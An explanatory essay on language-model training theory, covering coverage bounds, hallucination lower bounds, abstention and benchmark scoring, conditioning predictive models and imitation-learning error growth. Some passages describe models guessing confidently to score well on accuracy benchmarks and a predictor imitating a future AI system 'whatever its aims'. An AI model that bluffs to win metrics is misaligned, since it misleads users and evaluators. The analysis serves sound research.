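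With far more than 1,000 examples, the rare answer almost certainly appears often enough that the model estimates its probability to be at least half the true value. The model then covers both answers at any N above 2. Chen and colleagues combine the two cases, an answer common enough to learn and one too rare to matter much, into a bound on Cov_N proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ has much the same effect on KL.

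Their main theorem extends this beyond two answers. It assumes realisability, which means that the model class contains the data distribution. For N of at least 8, the maximum likelihood model then satisfies, with high probability and up to constant factors,

Cov_N ≤ (fine-scale complexity)/(n log N) + (coarse-scale complexity)/n

Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every member of the class. The first term requires a close approximation, whereas the second allows errors in log-probability proportional to log N. (The full statement also adds the approximation error to the first term.) Answer length does not appear explicitly, but it can affect the complexity of the class. For one simple family with few parameters, that complexity depends on length only logarithmically. By contrast, there is a case with the same kind of model where any estimator restricted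 to that class has at least a 25% chance of a KL divergence of at least H/(4n), where H is the number of tokens in an answer.

The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a model assigns a training answer 1/N of its true probability, the model's log likelihood on that answer is log N nats lower than the true distribution's. A model with poor coverage does this for many answers in a large sample, and the theorem limits how much likelihood it can gain on the others. Its total likelihood is therefore lower than that of the true distribution, which is also in the model class, so it cannot be the maximum likelihood model.

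Real training does not find the exact maximum. For plain stochastic gradient descent with one pass through the data, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which coverage gets worse as answers get longer. Normalising the size of each gradient removes this dependence on length in the linear models they analyse. They suspect that Adam, on which AdamW builds, has a similar advantage, but have not proved it.

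### The graph experiments

Chen and colleagues also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a start node, then 8, 16 or 24 layers of four nodes, then a target, and only some nodes in each layer led onwards. In 94% of prompts, only one path reached the target. In another 5%, half the layers had two usable nodes, and a rule that depended on every usable node in the graph determined which of the two the training path used. The models failed to learn that rule. In the last 1%, the training path was picked at random from 16 valid paths.

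At the end of training, KL divergence increased in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile stayed the same. A rough calculation for the 5% of prompts explains this. A model that guesses evenly at each choice gives the right path a probability 16 times too low with 8 layers and 4,096 times too low with 24, so the contribution to KL triples from 0.14 to 0.42 nats. For any N up to 16, the coverage profile counts the same 5% of prompts as failures at both depths.

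The design fixes that 5% in advance, so the result is less surprising than it looks. In practice, a model might also fail on a larger share of prompts when its answers are longer, which this experiment can't rule out.

Another experiment, with a more worrying result, used graphs with four valid paths each. A rule based on odd and even numbers determined which path appeared in the data. One rule applied in 90% of prompts and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied was possible in principle but too hard for the model to learn. The model first trained on an equal mixture of both rules and random choices, then on the 90/10 mixture.

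KL divergence fell throughout this second stage. Coverage improved at first and then deteriorated, as the model fit the majority better at the expense of paths that followed the minority rule. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not the best one for sampling. The coverage profile and KL predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N, where cross-entropy could even be anti-correlated with success.

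This can happen under misspecification, when the model effectively cannot represent the distribution it is learning. Chen and colleagues prove it for a simple case with only two candidate models. One is slightly wrong on common prompts but covers every answer. The other is exact on common prompts but makes some answers to rare prompts extremely unlikely. For some choices of the numbers, maximum likelihood picks the second model with a probability of at least one quarter, however large the sample. Certain convex model classes behave better, but neural networks do not generally belong to them.

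A developer can't measure the coverage profile on ordinary text because p is unknown. Distillation is an exception, since the teacher's probabilities are available. Chen and colleagues propose choosing among checkpoints by a tournament. The developer compares each checkpoint with every rival, counting the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability, and keeps the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this method found better checkpoints for sampling than choosing the lowest KL did. It seems to need little enough compute to try on large models, although the experiments cover only small transformers and synthetic graphs.

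### What later tuning needs from the base model

If a model gives correct answers a total probability of s, best-of-N sampling with a reliable test succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. With ten samples, this is 97% for s = 0.3 and 1% for s = 0.001. Selection can only find answers that the model already sometimes produces. Reinforcement learning on sampled answers has a similar limit, though its minimal requirements are not known.

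Chen and colleagues make this precise by comparing best-of-N with a target policy that does well on the task. If the model makes at most half of the target's answers M times too unlikely, then about 2M log(1/ε) samples bring the expected reward of best-of-N to within Cov_M + ε of the target's. Conversely, for any model and any target, there is some task on which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. This shortfall need not occur on every task. The model may reach the right result by a route that the target never takes, so covering the final answers can be enough even when the model does not cover the target's reasoning.

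Wang (2026) concludes in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that a model with a small prediction error must put most of its probability on plausible tokens. When later tuning uses that model as its reference, it effectively chooses among k plausible tokens instead of the full vocabulary of d, and a term in the bound on lost reward shrinks from order log d to order log k. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 50 of them plausible, the logarithm drops from 11.5 to 3.9. Most of this analysis leaves out errors from finite data.

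The guarantee for best-of-N weakens as correct answers become rarer in the corpus, and there is no guarantee if the corpus has none. Suppose the data distribution gives a correct answer 10% of the time and the model makes a share ε of the corpus's answers at least N/10 times too unlikely. The guarantee then allows an error of about 10ε. If correct answers appear only 1% of the time and ε is the share made at least N/100 times too unlikely, it allows about 100ε. Theorems about coverage of the corpus also treat its correct answers and its myths alike. The gum model in the table answers the question correctly 98% of the time, but its coverage counts as terrible because it makes 60% of the corpus's answers at least 50 times too unlikely.

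## Why the best predictor of text is not the wanted assistant

A language model with no error left would match the probabilities of human writing for every prompt, so its KL divergence would be zero and its coverage perfect. It would still give many bad replies to people who typed questions into it, for four separate reasons that differ a good deal in how hard they are to fix. Real models, which learn from a finite corpus, also produce falsehoods even if the corpus contains none.

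### Errors come back at the rate people make them

The best predictor answers the chewing-gum question with the myth 60% of the time, because 60% of the answers in the corpus give it. Choosing the most probable answer instead of sampling makes this worse, since the model then gives the myth every time.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. On the multiple-choice version, most models scored below chance, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, both in GPT-3 and in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models. The argument implies this trend, because a larger model fits the corpus, including its misconceptions, more closely. Lin and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the questions and concluded that odd phrasing did not explain most of the failures. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger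 models do worse, classifies the result as unwanted imitation.

The decline with size was specific to that generation of models. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark and improved substantially only after RLHF. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces.

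A developer can also address this problem by changing the training data, for example by filtering out most of the myth pages. But somebody first has to decide which pages are wrong, and the likelihood of the text contains no information about that.

### The next text may not be an answer

One time in ten, the gum question is followed by another quiz question, which is a perfectly good prediction but useless as a reply because it doesn't answer the question.

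*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular shop last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", perhaps along with "salad". If a model generates the whole sentence unprompted, however, the sentence is almost certainly made up. Any distribution over texts can be used either to suggest words or to make statements, but a good suggestion only has to be typical of what people write, while a good statement has to be true.

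The stray quiz question is easy to prevent. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", a good predictor will rarely continue with another question, because few real documents do. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this more thoroughly. The sandwich is a harder problem, because changing the prompt's format gives the model no information about what the woman had for lunch.

### Harm has no weight in the loss

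Suppose that one page in a thousand tells parents to make a child who has swallowed gum vomit, which is bad advice. A model that gives this continuation a probability of 0.002, and lowers everything else in proportion, has a KL divergence of

0.001 × log(0.001/0.002) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.998) ≈ 0.0003 nats

Over a million replies, that tiny excess loss corresponds to about a thousand more parents getting the bad advice. The half-trained model's loss was 0.040 nats too high, about 130 times as much, because it moved a tenth of its probability from the myth to a harmless quiz question.

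Making the model safer than its corpus raises the loss more than making it slightly more dangerous. If a developer cuts the probability of the bad advice from 0.001 to 0.0001, the loss rises by 0.0014 nats, over four times the increase from doubling the probability to 0.002. Further training on the same text would push the probability back up to 0.001.

The harm an error does also depends on how people use the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A developer could multiply the loss on each training example by some measure of harm, and the result would still be a weighted likelihood. But the weights would have to come from a person's judgment or from records of what happened after people followed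 the advice.

### Which of the authors should answer?

A web corpus contains the writing of doctors, trivia fans, advertisers, novelists and people who deliberately mislead others, and a good predictor must be able to continue all of it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) summarises an influential view from Shanahan and colleagues (2023). On this view, a language model is a simulator that can play many characters, and at any moment it holds a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far.

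In this example, quiz pages and medical pages are equally common, and the myth appears on 60% of the quiz pages and 10% of the medical pages. If someone types the bare question with no hint of the kind of page it belongs to, even a large model that can tell the two kinds apart can do no better than assign the myth the average probability, 35%. The model has to cover both kinds of page, so a person who wanted a doctor's answer gets a quiz writer's answer half the time.

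Suppose two developers train on this corpus, one to build a medical adviser and the other to build a convincing quack for a detective game. Maximum likelihood gives them the same model, and more text from the same sources would not change that. The problem would remain even if every page were true and harmless, because authors also differ in tone, in how much they explain and in whose interests they serve.

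### Falsehoods from a clean corpus

Kalai and colleagues prove that training on a corpus free of false statements would not be enough to make a model truthful. Their proof uses the model to classify texts as valid or invalid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members. The training distribution p gives errors no probability at all. The model q gives them a total probability of err = q(E), which is how often it produces a falsehood. The judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, mixes equal numbers of valid texts drawn from p and errors drawn evenly from E. The model labels a text as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and err_iiv is the share of texts that it labels wrongly. Let A be the set of texts above that threshold, and let δ = |q(A) − p(A)|, the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce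 a text from A. Then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof only requires adding up the mistakes. Twice the rate of wrong labels is the probability under p of valid texts outside A, plus the share of errors that lie inside A:

2·err_iiv = p(not A) + |E ∩ A|/|E|

Every error in A has model probability above 1/|E|, so the last term is at most q(E ∩ A). The first term is at most q(not A) + δ. Here q(not A) is the total probability of the errors and valid texts outside A. Each of those valid texts has probability at most 1/|E|, so q(not A) is at most q(E not in A) + |V|/|E|. Adding these bounds gives err + |V|/|E| + δ on the right, which is the original bound rearranged.

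An example with birthdays shows how tight the bound is. Suppose each text gives the birthday of one of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for each of the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, well above the threshold of 1/364,000, while each guess has a probability of 1/365,000, just below it. The model therefore labels every text about the 200 people as an error. This is wrong only for their true birthdays, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. Both p and q give A a probability of 0.8, so δ is zero.

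The bound is then 2 × 0.1 − 1,000/364,000, or about 19.7%. The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

### Why likelihood training keeps δ small

With a large enough δ, the bound would allow a model to make no errors. Kalai and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy works against this. Multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is one. The cross-entropy changes by

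−p(A) log s + log(s·q(A) + 1 − q(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not finished. A network flexible enough to make this one adjustment should end up with δ near zero.

This is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that assigns every text the same probability satisfies it. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing the shares of real and generated texts that exceed the threshold. As evidence from large models, Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, though the theorem uses a different form of calibration.

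### Facts that appear once

The 200 birthdays are missing because a finite corpus does not mention everyone. If about 1,600 of these texts were drawn at random, about 200 of the 1,000 people would never appear, and about 320 would appear exactly once. Those 320 single mentions are 20% of the texts, which matches the 20% of people who are missing. The two shares should be close, because the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new, a method due to Alan Turing.

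Kalai and colleagues use this to state a bound in terms of something that a developer can count. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random with no pattern to learn, and that the training texts sometimes reply "I don't know" instead. Let sr be the share of the N training examples that contain a question answered only once in the corpus. Let w be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

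err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound depends on the amount of training data. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion training examples, but less than 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient method can reach an error rate close to sr, the share of facts that appear exactly once, without losing calibration, so the bound can't be raised by much.

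The expected errors concern people the model has never read about, and the single mentions only indicate how common such people are. These mentions are often misread as the facts the model gets wrong, but a model may well memorise a birthday it has seen once.

The earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala proved a similar result for text generated without a prompt, by models that cannot abstain. They expected models to often make up posts about who ate what, since perhaps half of such posts appear only once in the training data. References to published papers usually appear several times, in other papers and on authors' websites, so this argument doesn't explain why a model would invent them. If models do invent references, there must be another cause, perhaps limited capacity.

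A poor model can fail even on facts with a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong.

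### Saying "I don't know"

A model can still avoid all falsehoods by answering every question with "I don't know". A more useful system could look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic and abstain on everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination, their term for a plausible falsehood, is inevitable only for base models.

In the birthday example, if the model replies "I don't know" about the 200 people, its error rate drops to zero. A now includes those replies, so q(A) is 1 while p(A) is still 0.8, and δ rises to 0.2, which takes the bound below zero. Likelihood training would undo this change. When a new text gives one of the missing birthdays, the guessing model's loss on the date is log 365, about 5.9 nats, while the abstaining model's loss is infinite because it gave the date no probability.

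Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus does not solve the problem, as Kalai and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper. People write "I don't know" about things they don't know themselves. A biographer who knows a birthday writes it down, and a model that imitates the biographer will also write a date, even if it has never seen the right one. To be useful, the model has to say "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge itself, and texts written before the model existed can't show when that is.

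Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They keep two assumptions of the 2024 paper: facts are rare among all possible statements, and the corpus gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and a larger corpus alone does not prevent this. The abstaining model avoids hallucination if its abstentions appear in the corpus. However, the result depends heavily on the second assumption, which excludes anything that follows from a rule, such as a multiplication that nobody has written down. Much of a language model's usefulness lies in new statements of that sort.

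*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) derives a related limit from the theory of computation. A program that must answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently expressive language will get some wrong. If it may abstain, it no longer has to make errors, but the difficulty is then how much it can still usefully answer.

### Why models go on guessing

Further training can teach a base model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining guesses largely on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, may still score an "I don't know" answer below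 a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

The 2026 paper reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote two answers to a question and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

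They propose stating the scoring rule in each question. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.75, an error loses three points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average and the model should abstain. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

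The theorem about guessing concerns incentives, and it doesn't establish how much of models' present guessing those incentives cause. It is also unclear whether models can follow a rule to abstain when their confidence is below a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a model that always abstains. Moon also ran his own tests on 12 checkpoints from four families of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

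The models' lack of information about their own accuracy does not fully explain this. In a further experiment, Moon gave each model the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that it only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. He also trained one 7-billion-parameter model on decisions matched to stated thresholds, but it did not follow new thresholds consistently. These are small models, and larger ones seem to respond better, but the results suggest that changing the test won't by itself produce models that abstain at the right time.

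### Can a good prompt do the job?

People who favour pure prediction have a good reply to much of this. The wanted answers are already somewhere in the distribution, so the developer can leave the objective alone and write a prompt that picks them out. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, develop the idea furthest. They compare a language model to a predictor of what a set of cameras will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into a training corpus. A prompt supplies part of the recording. The model infers what kind of situation would have produced it and predicts the rest:

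q(answer | prompt) = Σₖ q(source k | prompt) × q(answer | source k, prompt)

Adding a heading from a medical reference work to the prompt shifts the first factor from quiz pages to medical ones. In the gum example, this reduces the probability of the myth from 35% to nearly 10%, with no further training. A prompt can also specify a format, a tone and a level of detail, which prevents the stray quiz question and settles much of the choice between authors.

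Hubinger and colleagues also see an advantage for safety. Prediction is a simple goal, so they think developers have a better chance of training a network that really pursues it than one that pursues a more complicated goal. They called conditioning the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They count some forms of fine-tuning as conditioning, as well as prompting.

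Prompting alone can make a base model follow instructions to some degree. A 2023 method called URIAL does this with a fixed introduction and three example answers. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that URIAL still fell short of instruction fine-tuning, especially for more capable base models, and that adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap. Choosing good examples also expresses the developer's preferences about answers, but in the prompt instead of in the weights.

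### What a prompt cannot specify

A prompt can only describe things that leave a trace in text. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a diamond in a vault. An operator can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief might have put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt can contain the words "checked by doctors" but can't make the model condition on doctors having checked anything, because dishonest health sites use those words too. A web address would be a better clue to the source than a newspaper's name in the text, and developers can train on text tagged with addresses, but somebody can fake or mislabel a tag.

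The model may also explain the prompt in an unintended way, and its explanation can change as it gains information. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a text reporting that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family, but if it had learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead.

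A prompt that asks for work beyond what people can do may be more worrying. If the prompt presents a brilliant research paper from some years in the future, the most plausible author may be another AI system, and a good predictor would then imitate that system, whatever its aims. One suggestion is to write prompts that make a human author more likely, but this becomes harder as machines write more of the world's text.

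Conditioning on a prompt does not supply facts missing from the corpus. The bound of Kalai and colleagues also holds when the model answers prompts, with err_iiv and δ defined over questions and answers together. A prompt also does not add a penalty for harm. If careful doctors give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, a model that imitates them perfectly does too.

### A model that reads its own words as evidence

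The model also treats every earlier token the same way, whether a person or the model wrote it. This is a problem because words in existing text are evidence about their author and what the author knew, but the model's own words give it no such evidence.

If the model answers the bare question about gum with the myth, the chance under its distribution that it is continuing a quiz page rises from 50% to 86% (0.3/0.35). If a second question on digestion has its own myth at the same rates, the chance of another falsehood rises from 35% to 53%. If the first answer is something other than the myth, that chance falls to 25% instead. The average is still 35%, so a perfect predictor makes no more errors overall, but they cluster in conversations that start with an error.

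Douglas and colleagues describe a familiar example in which someone asks who wrote a research paper and the model guesses "Maxwell". The text now contains the claim that Maxwell is the author. People who wrote such sentences in the training data usually had the paper in front of them, so the model continues as if the name were right and adds more details based on it.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records of the expert's choice and the result, but not on what the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains the prize. When the model plays, it picks a box at random because it has no information about where the prize is. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds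 the prize, although the real chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as causal interventions. The model should learn from what follows its choice but not from the fact that it made the choice. Under this rule, it correctly predicts a one-half chance of a prize. Applying the rule requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, and for ordinary text nobody has a list of them. The problem disappears when the prompt already contains everything the expert relied on. This may partly explain why models answer questions about a document better when the document is in the prompt.

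A larger model trained on more of the same data would not help, because the model's predictions about the recorded experts are already correct. Douglas and colleagues show that a similar error arises when an operator conditions a model on success. In their game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The training records come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only a quarter of the time, so only a third of the winning games start with a diamond. A model asked to continue a winning game therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would have been certain to win after a first diamond, because it would have chosen two more.

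Douglas and colleagues fix this by retraining the model on its own games and again conditioning on a win. The model plays its later moves better than the random players did, so a first diamond now always leads to a win. The chance of starting with one rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. They prove that repeated retraining converges to the best policy, and small transformers trained on artificial data from simple games moved in that direction. Each round still fits the model to examples, but the model generates those examples, and something outside the text has to record which games it won.

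## Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pre-training loss and changes the text that the model imitates. Given a set of demonstrations, or prompts with chosen answers, training maximises

Σᵢ Σₜ log π(token t of answer i | prompt i, tokens 1 … t−1 of answer i)

The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. If p(y|x) is the distribution the demonstrations come from, the best-fitting model π minimises KL(p‖π), averaged over prompts, which is the same forward KL as before with a new target. In the chewing-gum example, the model had learned to repeat the myth 60% of the time. If hired writers always answer that question correctly, minimising the same loss on their demonstrations pushes the myth's probability towards zero.

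Robotics researchers call this method behaviour cloning. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a policy learns to act by copying an expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt plus the answer so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each action adds its token to the state. Results about behaviour cloning in driving and game playing therefore apply to language models if their assumptions hold.

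### What demonstrations can teach

Demonstrations work well for teaching anything visible in the text of a good answer. They can teach the model to answer a question instead of adding another one, to write in a certain format, and to stay in one role. They can also teach it which of the corpus's many authors to imitate. The base model can already write like a medical page, so fine-tuning mostly has to make that style the default. Demonstrations about sunburn or headaches can help with this even if none of them mentions gum.

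A demonstration cannot express that one answer is better than another. Suppose the model gives the myth a probability of 0.6, a plain correct answer 0.3, and a fuller correct answer, which also explains when to see a doctor, 0.1. The developer demonstrates the plain answer. If we treat the three answers as single tokens and take one training step of size 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Answer | Before | After |
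|---|---|---|
| Myth | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Plain correct answer (demonstrated) | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Fuller correct answer | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The fuller answer may be the best of the three, but its probability falls because it isn't the one in the dataset. The myth's probability falls further only because it started higher.

Training on demonstrations cannot directly discourage a bad answer. Leaving the answer out of the dataset lowers its probability only as a side effect of raising the probability of others. A developer could reverse the sign of the loss for bad answers, but log-probability has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it indefinitely. Even with a bounded penalty, somebody would have to label the bad answers, and the objective would no longer be the likelihood of the demonstrations.

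### Do errors compound?

Exposure bias affects any cloned policy, since one mistake can take it to states that the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

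J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the total cost over T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, π* is the expert, and ε is the learner's average chance of a mistake in states the expert visits. When the expert always acts the same way in a given state, a short argument gives the bound. The chance that the first mistake happens at a given step is at most the error rate at that step. These rates add up to Tε, and a first mistake can spoil at most T steps.

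Some tasks come close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006), where the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With an error rate ε of 0.001 and T = 500 steps, that is about 92 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if the learner always received the correct previous output. The formula fits a task in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses it.

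In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the right action in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For language models, a person would have to supply the right next token after each of the model's half-finished sentences, which is hardly practical. On-policy distillation does something similar with a larger model as the expert.

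Some researchers have concluded that token-by-token imitation has a built-in limit. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem comes from counting mistakes one step at a time. Log loss fits the probability of a whole answer. They measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum over answers of (√π(y|x) − √π*(y|x))², averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can represent, n the number of demonstrations, and R the largest total reward that an answer can earn. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ

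expected reward lost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The bound on lost reward does not explicitly include the length of the answer. The proof considers the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an answer. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. The lost reward is at most R times that chance, with no further penalty for drifting away from the expert's states.

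This assumes that Π contains the expert, which is the realisability condition from the coverage theorem. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as a transformer does, or log |Π| grows with length. R must stay fixed as answers get longer, which suits a single grade for the whole answer but not a reward for every token. The guarantee is weaker for experts who are not deterministic, such as human writers. The table omits constants and smaller terms, and H is the length of the answer.

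| Setting | Bound on reward lost |
|---|---|
| Counting mistakes, reward at every token | H² log\|Π\| / n |
| Log loss, deterministic expert, one grade per answer | log\|Π\| / n |
| Log loss, deterministic expert, reward at every token | H log\|Π\| / n |
| Log loss, varying expert, one grade per answer | √(log\|Π\| / n) |
| Log loss, varying expert, reward at every token | H √(log\|Π\| / n) |

In the last row, keeping the loss below a fixed level still takes a number of demonstrations proportional to H². Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method avoids this, even one that can question the expert during training. For a network with billions of parameters, log |Π| is also too large for the bounds to give a useful estimate of how much reward is lost, but they do show how the loss depends on length.

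The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Imitators with the same architecture as their experts lost no more reward on longer episodes of a simulated walking task or an Atari game. On a language-like task, closing brackets in the right order, they did worse as sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

Rohatgi and colleagues found that the dependence on length returns without realisability. In some cases the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, but minimising log loss gives one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, up to a constant limit. They prove that every objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it in principle but requires an impractical minimax optimisation. They also show, under a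 standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simple class of models.

Imitation can therefore avoid quadratic growth, but language models don't clearly meet the conditions for this. Copying a fairly uniform set of answers is probably closer to realisable than copying the whole web, though a small model trained on a much stronger model's answers may still fall well short. All of these bounds compare the model with its demonstrators, so a loss of zero only means that the model does as well as they do.

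### Facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a demonstration gives the birthday of someone the model has no information about. Training on it raises the probability of that date, and also of giving some date instead of answering "I don't know". Prompts about other obscure people have similar internal vectors, so this tendency can spread to them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that behaviour cloning can teach a model to make things up in this way.

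In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on Google's PaLM 2-S base model, using short factual questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is located. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of four examples, taking the most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact counted as "highly known" if the most probable answer was right every time, and as "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

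They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size and tested it on new questions. One set of runs stopped when accuracy on development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and another continued for 50 passes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
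|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the questions wrong that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the damage came late. Across datasets with different shares of unknown facts, a linear formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

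accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data: known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of data: unknown facts learned)

Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts. The model did better after training on facts that it sometimes got right than after training only on the facts it knew best. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other controlled studies that found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, both in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

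*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model learned the question format within one or two passes and reached 93% accuracy on known facts held out of training. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, but stayed high when the training data contained only known facts.

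They then tested why this happens by teaching the model invented places. Some had names resembling real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points for the city-like names and by at most 4 for the codes. If the model were only learning to assert things it doesn't know, the type of name shouldn't have mattered. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the new names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representations. New facts therefore seem to overwrite similar old ones.

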